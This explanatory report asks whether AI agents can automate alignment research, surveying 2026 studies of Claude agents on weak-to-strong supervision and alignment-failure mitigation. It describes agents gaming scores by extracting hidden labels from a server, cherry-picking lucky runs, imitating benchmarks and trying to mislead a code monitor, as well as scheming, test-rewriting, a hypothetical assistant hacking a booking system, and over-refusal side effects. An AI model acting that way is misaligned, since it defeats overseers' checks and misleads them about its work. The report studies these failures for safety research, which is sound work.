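# Can AI systems automate alignment research? The evidence, and the state of imitation and latent-knowledge proposals

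## What does it mean to automate alignment research?

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and of finding out whether they do. Automating it means handing a growing share of that work to AI agents, which propose ideas, write and run experiments, interpret the results and are eventually meant to help judge whether the next system is safe enough to use. The motive is mostly speed. AI systems already do part of the work of building their successors, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in August 2026 that safety research needs its own automation to keep pace. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives much the same reason. If automated research speeds up AI progress enough, people will have very little calendar time to notice a problem and react.

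### How developers make a language model, and what can go wrong

These agents are large language models with tools attached. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers make one in two stages.

The first stage is pretraining, in which a training program gives the network an enormous body of text, has it predict each next word from the words before, and adjusts the weights after each prediction to make the correct word slightly more probable. This produces a base model, which only continues text in a plausible way. If someone types in a question, the model may continue with an answer or with more questions, because the internet also contains lists of questions.

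Post-training turns the base model into something useful. Developers usually begin by training it on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a scorer grades each attempt, and training makes the kinds of behaviour that scored well more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people say which of two answers they prefer, and these preferences are used to train a second model, whose predictions serve as the grade. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped to introduce RLHF at OpenAI, thinks it "will probably break down at some point" (BetaKit, 2026, *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*). A program can also do the grading, for instance by running the model's code against a set of tests. Developers call the trained model an agent when they give it a command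 line or a browser and let it work through many steps unattended.

Training favours outputs that score well, but neither stage writes a goal into the network, and quite different internal dispositions could produce the same outputs. In an example from TIME, a chief executive asks a future model to maximise her company's profits and gets a plan too complex for her to evaluate. The plan may make money, or it may help the model gain power for an agenda of its own, and she cannot tell which before acting on it.

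Shah and colleagues use "misalignment" for cases where an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. They define "knowingly" broadly enough to include an instinctive bias from training. In an example from Google DeepMind (2025), a user asks an AI assistant for cinema tickets, and the assistant hacks into the booking system to get seats that other people already hold.

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. For example, a model that cannot make its program pass the tests may rewrite the tests. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks. On such tasks a model can only cheat or admit defeat, so the rate on ordinary work is presumably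 lower. Penalties don't reliably prevent cheating, because models sometimes respond by cheating more cleverly, according to Christiano and Wiblin (2026) in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*.

Scheming, the covert, strategic pursuit of a hidden objective, is worse and appears less often in the evidence. A scheming agent might do excellent work wherever it expects to be checked, but weaken the one test that would expose it. By the definition Bowkis and colleagues use, an agent can occasionally hack its rewards without being a schemer. So an agent with no secret plan can still produce wrong research, and much of the dispute over automation is about such agents.

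### What alignment researchers do, and which parts have right answers

Much of an alignment researcher's daily work is like that of any other machine-learning researcher. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a scheme from the research institute Epoch AI to divide AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing the study, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing the results and communicating them. For example, a researcher who suspects that a model flatters its users has to decide whether the question is worth a month of work, design a test that separates flattery from honest agreement, write the code, run it on several models, read the transcripts, and work out whether the difference she finds would matter outside the test.

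Other alignment work involves no experiments. Some theorists try to prove what a training method can guarantee. Other researchers try to frame the problem better, for example by asking what "intended" should mean for a system whose plans nobody can follow. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes empirical research, this conceptual work, and the engineering work of making a particular system more aligned. He expects agents to take over empirical research first, because it needs nearly the same skills as making AI more capable. He counts designing metrics as conceptual work, although in practice experimenters do it and often find it the hardest part.

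The difference between research tasks that matters most for automation is how easily people can tell good work from bad. A task is crisp if people can verify success and experts agree on the right answers, as with proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment. Fuzzy tasks have no clear evaluation criteria, and competent experts may disagree about the result. Bowkis and colleagues, who take this spectrum from the alignment researcher Jan Leike, give the example of deciding what a research paper implies. Choosing which project deserves a year's computing budget is also fuzzy, as is judging whether twenty encouraging test results show that a system is safe.

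Fuzzy tasks are not necessarily difficult. Nobody can write down exact criteria for whether a photograph contains a bus, but people judge it very well. The problem is hard-to-supervise tasks, where human judgement of the results is systematically flawed, so asking more people, or asking them to try harder, may only repeat the error.

Alignment research involves more fuzzy work than capabilities research. Researchers can measure a model's progress in mathematics with a benchmark, but they can't safely test whether a very capable system would do serious harm by giving it the chance. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and signals from inside the network, and then judge what it implies about the system they care about. Even tasks that seem well defined require such judgements. An agent told to search for bad behaviour must still choose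 which behaviours to look for, what scenario to build and how to interpret the outcome. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains that the company deliberately chose a problem with a single objective score when it set agents to work on alignment in April 2026.

The distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks loosely predicts what agents have taken over so far. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) writes that Claude now produces almost all the research code for the alignment work he describes at Anthropic and runs standard workflows mostly by itself. It also reads most of the transcripts, although that is not a crisp task. He reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks after much of a year's effort, and he does not really know why. At OpenAI, high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what researchers' coding agents produced in August 2026.

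Leike is somewhat reassured that his team spends only a small part of its time on decisions of research taste, or judging which ideas are worth pursuing. But hours may be the wrong measure of how much these decisions matter, because a team can choose a metric in an afternoon and that choice can determine whether the next six months of experiments produce useful evidence.

### From an essay to company policy

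On 29 March 2022 Leike, then at OpenAI, published an essay called "A minimal viable product for alignment" on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. For a start-up, a minimal viable product is the least it can build that does the job. Leike proposed that researchers stop aiming for a once-and-for-all solution and instead build a system just aligned and capable enough to speed up alignment research on its successors.

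A system that automates alignment research would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, since it could work faster and try many things in parallel. It would not need access to the open internet. It would also relieve a shortage of talent, because the field had more promising projects than people to pursue them, and a company can buy computing power more easily than it can find researchers. People would still pick out the good proposals, which Leike found much easier than thinking them up. The main drawback, which Leike also named, is that a system that can do alignment research is probably close to being able to do AI research in general, so the same advance might speed up AI progress more than it speeds up alignment.

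OpenAI took up the idea the following year, when *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. Its goal was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The term refers to an AI agent that proposes, runs and evaluates alignment experiments with little or no human help. The team gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by the announcement on 5 July. *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, describes the plan as first building a trustworthy human-level researcher, then using it to solve the remaining problems.

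To reach that goal, OpenAI planned to use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems on tasks too hard for people to evaluate alone, an approach called scalable oversight. It also planned to study how models generalize from supervised tasks to tasks that people can't supervise. It would then automate the search for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns inside the network. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods detected them.

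The programme lasted less than a year. Sutskever left in May 2024, Leike resigned the same week, and OpenAI moved the remaining staff of about 25 to other teams. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never received anything close to the promised share and that OpenAI routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One said nobody had ever settled how to calculate the 20%. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, so this is one side's account, although Leike also said publicly that his team had at times been "struggling for compute".

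The team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but it had little opportunity to try the larger plan. The team's end is therefore poor evidence about whether the plan can work, though it is better evidence of what can happen to such a plan when it has to share chips with product work.

By 2026, nearly all the leading developers shared some version of the idea, whether stronger or weaker. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and expects that this system could also do alignment research. In the same post, OpenAI concedes that it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors with little human intervention. Fortune (2026) reports that many AI safety experts fear that process, while others hope it will yield a breakthrough on alignment.

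Leike, now at Anthropic, describes the goal as a model that is as good as his team at alignment research and that the team trusts more than itself to do it well. Anthropic has said it might one day want Claude to align its stronger successors directly. Google DeepMind's 2025 position is the most guarded. Shah and colleagues expect AI to take on more safety tasks, but they do not design their approach mainly around building a system for that purpose. Zvi Mowshowitz, a persistent critic, dismisses the whole strategy as "no plan" in *The Curve Bends You* (2026).

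### The chain from one agent to the next

Bowkis and colleagues criticize the plan, but they describe it more precisely than most of its supporters do. They treat AI development as a sequence of increasingly capable agents, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on.

1. Human researchers satisfy themselves that agent 0 is not scheming.
2. Many copies of agent 0 work alongside the human researchers on methods for aligning agent 1, and on ways of testing whether the methods have worked.
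3. The results go into a safety assessment, an estimate of P(agent 1 is not scheming | evidence), the probability that agent 1 is not scheming given everything the research has turned up.
4. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys agent 1, which joins the research workforce.
5. Agent 1 then helps to align and assess agent 2, agent 2 does the same for agent 3, and the process repeats up to systems far beyond human ability.

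This approach is attractive because humans never have to align a superintelligence directly. Each agent N aligns a successor, agent N+1, that is only somewhat more capable, and the hope is that agent N can do the extra research needed for such a small step. The estimate in step 3 has to be calibrated as well as reassuring, so about 95% of the systems given a 95% chance of being safe should turn out to be safe. If agent 1 is going to do research itself, the estimate has to cover not only scheming but also whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess agent 2.

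People do less of the work as automation advances. Early on, they set the targets and weigh the evidence themselves. Later, the agents devise the research programmes and increasingly write the safety assessments, and people's role is roughly that of a funding body reading reports from its grant-holders.

A chain of this kind is less likely to be sound than any single handover in it. If, for illustration, each handover has a 95% chance of being sound given that all the earlier ones were, the chance that ten in a row are sound is 0.95^10, or about 60%. There is also little reason to expect later handovers to correct a bad one, because a faulty agent 3 would produce part of the evidence about agent 4.

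The researchers and agent N might fail to find any way of aligning agent N+1 and know that they had failed, in which case they could stop. Other failures would be hidden. A scheming agent might sabotage the research, or an agent with no such intention might make mistakes that nobody catches.

### Three grounds for trust

People therefore need some reason to trust the research that agent N produces, and the most direct way to get one is to check it. Leike told the 80,000 Hours podcast that evaluating work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research. For example, a referee can find an error in a proof she could not have written. To the extent that this holds, people can use research from a system whose motives they do not fully trust. It holds most clearly for crisp tasks, but the plan also requires fuzzy ones.

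If people cannot check the work, they might still trust it because of how it was produced. If a system did what trusted human researchers would have done in the same situation, or accurately predicted what they would write, people could reasonably give it some of the trust they give those researchers. This approach depends on how faithful the imitation is and on whether a faithful imitation would be capable enough to help.

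The remaining possibility is to get the system to report the information it holds. An agent that has produced a flawed safety assessment may well have information in its network that reveals the flaw. If people could reliably extract that information, they would not have to find the flaw unaided. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano founded, described this problem in a 2021 report and called it eliciting latent knowledge. The following sections cover the three grounds in this order, beginning with the work that agents can already do and how well people can check it.

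## How well do AI agents do when an alignment problem can be scored?

AI agents have done their most impressive alignment research on problems where a program can grade every attempt. Most of the evidence comes from three studies published between March and August 2026 by researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program, a fellowship for safety research. In each study, Claude agents tried to improve a score with little human help. Anthropic was testing its own agents, which is a good reason to look closely at the baselines.

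### Weak-to-strong supervision

The April study took up a problem from OpenAI's Superalignment team. If AI systems become much more capable than people, people will have to train them using judgements that are sometimes wrong. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues on that team proposed studying this with two language models, a weak one standing in for the human supervisor and a strong one standing in for the superhuman system. The weak model labels a set of training examples, getting many of them wrong, and the researchers train the strong model on those labels. The strong model might learn to reproduce the weak model's mistakes. But it may have already learned a good deal about the task in pretraining, and even faulty labels may be enough to bring that out.

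The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model would reach if researchers trained it on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that is right 64.6% of the time has recovered 4.6 of the 20 points between them, so its PGR is 0.23. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it reaches the ceiling despite the teacher's mistakes.

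Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used two small Qwen models, with about 0.5 billion and 4 billion weights. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR on held-out test examples was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem, each in its own isolated computing environment, with a shared forum for findings and a shared store of code. They could not see the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR. After five days and about 800 agent-hours, the agents had reached a PGR of 0.97, at a cost of roughly $18,000.

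This comparison favors the agents. The two researchers were tuning published methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had the researchers' code to start from. The agents also had far more time. Even working round the clock for seven days, the two researchers would have put in only 336 hours. It is hard to tell from these figures how well good researchers would do with the same freedom, but the agents clearly found methods that beat the published ones on this dataset.

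Most of the methods are understandable. One, which reached a PGR of 0.78, tries to work out where the teacher goes wrong. It asks the untrained strong model each question in several wordings and compares the answers with the teacher's label. It uses the pattern of agreement to estimate how reliable the teacher is on different kinds of example, corrects the labels accordingly and trains the student on them. It then uses the student's predictions to correct the labels again. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking such ideas than they would have needed to come up with them, as Leike's argument about evaluation implies. They expect checking to get harder if developers reward agents only for results.

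People still supplied starting ideas as well as the score. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague one, such as using interpretability tools (which examine a network's internals) or reweighting the training data. Without these hints the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although Anthropic reports that they still reached almost three times the human baseline. More guidance did not always help. In early trials, agents performed worse with a fixed workflow than without one. An agent without a fixed workflow would often test an idea with an experiment that used little compute before starting a full training run.

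The researchers tested whether two of the methods worked beyond the original dataset by applying them to two new tasks, judging whether solutions to maths problems were correct and judging whether computer programs were correct. They allowed themselves to retune the settings but not to change the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on code, because it relied heavily on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were poor on that task.

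The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The result improved by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported in its headline that the results "vanished in production". Both The Decoder and Anthropic's announcement describe this as a trial of the best method, but according to the technical write-up, it was the label-correcting method, which had a PGR of 0.78. The trial therefore doesn't show how the top-scoring method would have done. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of asking the production model for its preferences was too crude. One failed trial of one method is weak evidence, but it is the study's only evidence about a model that people actually use.

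### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise the PGR that did not involve learning from a weak teacher. On maths, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On code, the researchers had collected programs from several language models to prevent shortcuts based on any one model's style. One agent grouped the programs by the model that had written them and worked out which groups tended to be correct. Agents also wrote and ran tests for the programs, which gave the right labels without using the teacher or the student.

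Running the tests counts as reward hacking here because the experiment was meant to find out what to do when no such check exists, and the score did not reflect that purpose. In ordinary programming, running them would be sensible.

Other tricks exploited the scoring server. Training a network involves some randomness, so the same method gives slightly different results each time. One agent trained many versions, kept the one with the best test score and used it to train the next generation. Agents also extracted correct labels from the server. For each of the five test examples they were least sure about, they changed only that prediction and checked whether their PGR went up or down, which revealed the correct label.

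None of the researchers had predicted these hacks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic disqualified the hacked entries it detected. Unlimited scoring can also inflate results more subtly, because agents that choose between methods by test score will partly choose ones that scored well by luck. The PGR of 0.97 is probably somewhat too high for this reason, and the transfer results are better evidence of what the agents achieved.

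Researchers often guard against shortcuts by testing on examples that differ from the training data, such as harder questions. This didn't rule out the shortcuts on maths and code, which came from how the study's researchers had built the datasets and also worked on the harder test questions. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

### Ten alignment failures

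The August study closed some of these loopholes. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents submit a trained model instead of predictions, so an agent could no longer flip one answer to discover a label. The agents worked on ten kinds of bad behaviour, one at a time, using small models that showed the behaviour in question. Several benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, measured each kind. The procedure ran as follows:

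1. Four Claude agents surveyed the research literature.
2. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel. Each read the survey and the leaderboard, picked a method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any result.
3. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, read the code. It rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. Another monitor checked that the paper matched the code.
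4. The method trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result for all five agents to see.

The agents repeated steps 2 to 5 for up to 48 hours or until they stopped improving, and usually tried 150 to 220 methods per failure.

A method's score on each benchmark was the fraction of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. The overall score was the geometric mean of the three scores (the cube root of their product), so the agents couldn't do well by perfecting the easy benchmarks and neglecting the hard one. For example, a method that scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 would have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43. A method that left any benchmark at or below its starting point scored zero overall.

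The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, as Chen and colleagues report:

| Failure | Behaviour penalized | Model trained | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy for what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
| Deception | Stating something it knows to be false, under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data it processes | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
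| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's group shape the content | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing personal information | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Power seeking | Harmful or covert acts for needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
| Hallucination | Claims that a given source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
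| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

Each failure also had one benchmark that the agents never saw, which tested the same behaviour in a different setting. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The methods also worked when the researchers used them to train models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

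The most independent test used Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test. A judge then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure and conversation length, but by widely varying amounts. On prompt injection, the winning method lowered the rating from 8.7 to 2.1. On deception, where the same kind of search had closed 82% of the benchmark gap, the rating fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, a little over a quarter of the way to 1. A method from the middle of the deception leaderboard did as well in the audit as the winner. Chen and colleagues ran this comparison on only two failures, so they leave open whether audit results really level off as benchmark scores rise.

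They also gave agents only one benchmark to improve. For prompt injection, the resulting method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2.0% on another and −11.9% on a third, where the model got worse. It closed 69.4% on the benchmark that the main study had kept hidden for prompt injection. A researcher who relied on that hidden benchmark alone would have wrongly concluded that the method worked in general.

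The researchers rejected methods that significantly reduced a model's scores on tests of general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions, because a model can become safer by becoming less useful. This check was fairly loose. On the instruction-following test, which used 200 prompts, a method failed only if the score dropped by roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods lowered that score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. No single drop was statistically significant, but if the runs were independent, all ten scores would fall by chance only about once in a thousand times. The runs weren't quite independent, since some used the same model. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a more cautious version of the paper, says the methods "largely" preserve general capability.

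Some agents still cheated. After the runs, Opus 4.8 reviewed the records of all 1,601 methods and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, and one reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases an agent built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight an agent tried to mislead the monitor about a forbidden plan. Some cases involved more than one of these behaviors. None of the winning methods was among the 39. However, detection depended partly on agents writing down what they were doing, and Anthropic warns that future models might not do so.

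### Larger models and a stronger successor

Fixing one failure at a time could make another worse, so in two further runs, twelve agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of harmful behaviour together in open models of 32 and 72 billion weights. The best acceptable methods scored 21.6% and 38.7% on a measure that rewards improving all ten. The failures mostly improved together, but the models became less willing to answer harmless questions. On the smaller model, one method scored 48.0% but failed the researchers' checks because the model refused too many of these questions. Excessive refusal accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections in that run. If the researchers had not anticipated this side effect, they would have counted the method as a success.

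Another experiment tested a small version of the chain in which each agent aligns a more capable successor. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best, with around 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

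Petri was no longer an independent test, as it had been for the small models, because the agent was now trying to raise the Petri score. That weakens what looks like the study's most striking result. Anthropic describes the data as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but the two amounts of data are not really comparable, because the production procedure presumably has to deal with far more than ten failures. The experiment does suggest that a weaker model can improve a stronger one's measured behaviour when people supply the audit. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would survive the extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks that a production model would normally go through.

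### The comparison with human researchers

The August study also recruited 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety (2.5 years on average), each of whom had written a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to propose a method, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The research team implemented each idea and scored it on the same benchmarks. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the human participants received $150 an hour.

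Anthropic illustrates the result with deception, on which the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people closed 20%. The agents' figure is the average of their best results over several runs, while the human figure is the average of all six human ideas. Anthropic says the agents' method did 20% better than the best human idea, which means that idea closed about 70% of the gap.

Even that comparison isn't fair, because the researchers had to submit a finished proposal without ever seeing a score, while the agents could try something, see what went wrong and try again. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, though some of those ideas might have needed only a small correction. In effect, the study compared a first attempt with the best of roughly 150. Taking the best of many noisy scores also inflates the result. If 150 equally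 good methods had scores with a typical random error of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. Luck of that size can't explain the result on jailbreaks, where the agents closed 67% of the gap and the best of seven human ideas closed about 10%. The lack of any chance to revise might explain a good part of that difference.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge all this and do not treat the result as a direct contest. In the abstract of the more cautious version of their paper, they call the human methods "one-shot". They propose that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine what the agents find. It would be useful to know how the researchers behind the human methods would have done with a week, a leaderboard and a few assistants to run their experiments.

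The researchers also tested whether human ideas make a good starting point for agents. They gave 30 teams of agents one human proposal each, told them to implement it faithfully first, and then let them develop or abandon it. Another 30 teams chose their own direction, and the two groups finished with similar scores. On jailbreaks, giving each of the five agents on a team a different human idea did not help either. Those teams began with a wider range of methods, but the extra variety disappeared after about 20 attempts.

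This seems to conflict with the April study, where different starting points helped a great deal. The difference may be because the August agents all began with a survey of published research, which already gave them plenty of human ideas. Chen and colleagues similarly caution that the experiment does not test whether human ideas help at all. The agents mostly improved on known techniques. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, as an earlier paper had proposed. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both relied on training the model to give the same honest answer with and without pressure. The result suggests that agents working on a well-studied problem with a clear score don't need an expert to tell them where to start. It is weaker evidence about problems with little published research.

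### A3 and the repair of a single fault

The earliest of the three studies, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), gave its agents a narrower job. The process starts from one example of a model misbehaving. An agent forms a hypothesis about what kind of request triggers the behaviour, then generates harmful requests of that kind and harmless ones that look similar. It revises the hypothesis based on how often the model fails. Another agent then decides how to mix this material with ordinary training data, trains the model, and adjusts the mixture and settings over repeated attempts. The agents don't invent training methods, so their work is closer to good engineering than to research, but somebody would otherwise have to do it by hand.

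The aim was a failure rate below 5% with almost no loss of capability and as few needless refusals as possible. For sycophancy in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the failure rate was 5.3% on generated test requests unlike those used in training. On an outside sycophancy benchmark, the rate fell from 68% to 42%. Accuracy on a political neutrality benchmark rose from 45.7% to 70.4%, and scores on two general capability tests hardly changed. The two sycophancy figures come from different tests, so they needn't agree, but a developer who saw only the 5.3% would have been far too optimistic.

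The approach worked less well on Llama 3.1, which lost its general abilities much more easily during training. With the settings that suited Qwen, a comparison method reduced Llama's score on a general knowledge test from 46% to 12%. The agent avoided this by using ordinary material for 85% of the training data. That left little data for the repair, and sycophancy fell by only a little over two points. Zhang and colleagues recommend including safety data in a model's general post-training instead of adding it afterwards.

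### Where the score comes from

In all three studies, people decided what counted as success. The results are good evidence that agents can search effectively for methods that raise a score people already trust, but raising a score doesn't show whether it measures alignment. For example, Chen and colleagues distinguish a model that lies under pressure from one that lies because someone told it to, and note that a fix for one may not work for the other. They chose the hidden benchmark to test the same kind of lying as the benchmarks the agents worked on. The 82% therefore describes progress on one kind of deception in one small model, and it provides little evidence about a capable model that deceives people for reasons of its own.

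Agents might eventually build the benchmarks too. Li, Jin and colleagues tested this at Meta in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), using benchmarks for research skills rather than alignment. An agent running on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 designed ten tasks, had other models attempt them and revised the tasks over ten rounds. With no human direction, it produced a benchmark on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100, so the benchmark is nearly useless for telling strong models apart.

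Detailed human direction helped produce harder benchmark tasks. For a benchmark on whether authors had answered their reviewers' criticisms, a one-sentence brief led to tasks on which Opus 5 scored 83.1. With a full specification and a selection of source material, the score fell to 65.9. On a second benchmark, about avoiding research ideas already known to fail, the same change lowered the score less, from 90.7 to 84.4. The result without this added help comes from a single run, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the source material.

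An agent can make any benchmark hard by making it impossible, so Li and colleagues had a model check each benchmark for validity. It caught some basic errors. In one benchmark, supposedly neutral evidence files gave away the answers. In another, the agent cited a book chapter but had saved only a university's home page. The checker was itself Muse Spark 1.1, so it may well have shared some of the designer's blind spots. The same paper introduces HackBench, a test on which current agents were not good enough at locating reward hacks, which is a concern for any study that relies on a model to catch cheating.

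Some failures have no benchmark, because they are new or seemed too minor in weaker models for anyone to write one. An agent that works by raising a score has no score to raise in these cases. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model on the problems that appeared in one generation of AI systems to forecast such failures in the next. But the training data would consist of failures that people had noticed, so it is unclear how much the model would help with the ones they had missed.

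## How well do AI agents do open-ended research?

Without a benchmark, a researcher has to decide what evidence would settle the question and notice when her evidence doesn't. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents can do this. They gave agents a central question from each of two papers, written by different groups of researchers and not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. The original papers' authors then graded the agents' papers as they would a submission to NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

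Other groups have submitted AI-written papers to conferences for blind review, and a few were accepted. But acceptance is a noisy measure of quality. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes. Someone who has spent months on the same question is harder to fool than a conference reviewer, but may prefer their own answer.

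### Two questions and two rejections

One question came from a group at the UK's AI Security Institute and was close to ordinary alignment work. It was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the tabular data a model receives no longer resembles its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage, rented chips and web access. It could also send drafts to AI reviewers, including one that was given only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form.

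The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments, repairing crashing machines and writing code to reproduce their results. People fixed a bug in the agent software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but they didn't have to rescue any experiments. The graders were impressed by the literature reviews and said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

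The agents ran into trouble when those ideas didn't work. The agent on the personas question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent took 14 hours to rule out all six approaches it considered, relying on small tests and artificial changes to the data. It never changed direction after that, and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this inference "a huge leap" and gave it 1 out of 6, a strong reject. The personas paper got a 2, also a reject.

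The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But it listed the fatal problems among many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. They added caveats and narrowed their claims when they needed a better experiment. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

An honest agent could damage alignment research in this way, for example by wrongly concluding that a method for detecting deception doesn't work. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in these runs. The agents dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them, and the main agent noticed all five times that helper agents misreported results. The agents in the scored experiments cheated more, perhaps because they were trying to raise a score.

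Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Some of the study's core team also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. Before the runs, twelve of their collaborators gave a median 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept. Most also wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in technical errors.

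The study also had no human comparison. The original papers took much longer than six days, and a good researcher with the agents' deadline might not have produced an acceptable paper. But the graders objected mainly to the choice of data and the reasoning, which more time would not obviously have fixed.

Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software. The agent found real data of the right kind, but it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, so the results may understate what the best agents could do.

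### How much of their research the companies hand over

AI companies report much more automation than this study suggests, mainly because they count the tasks that agents take part in. In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which rates its research and engineering work on a scale that Epoch AI devised. The scale runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, no human involvement. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

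Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured was at AL5.

Anthropic built the index by sampling about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorting them into 542 task types at different levels of detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how far AI was involved in each, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. Independent ratings would be useful because a developer's model is judging its own contribution. The sharp rise may also depend partly on where the threshold falls. If an agent that used to need close direction now needs only supervision, the whole task moves into the 26%, even if the agent improved only modestly. The 26%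 also includes any tasks that an agent led but did badly.

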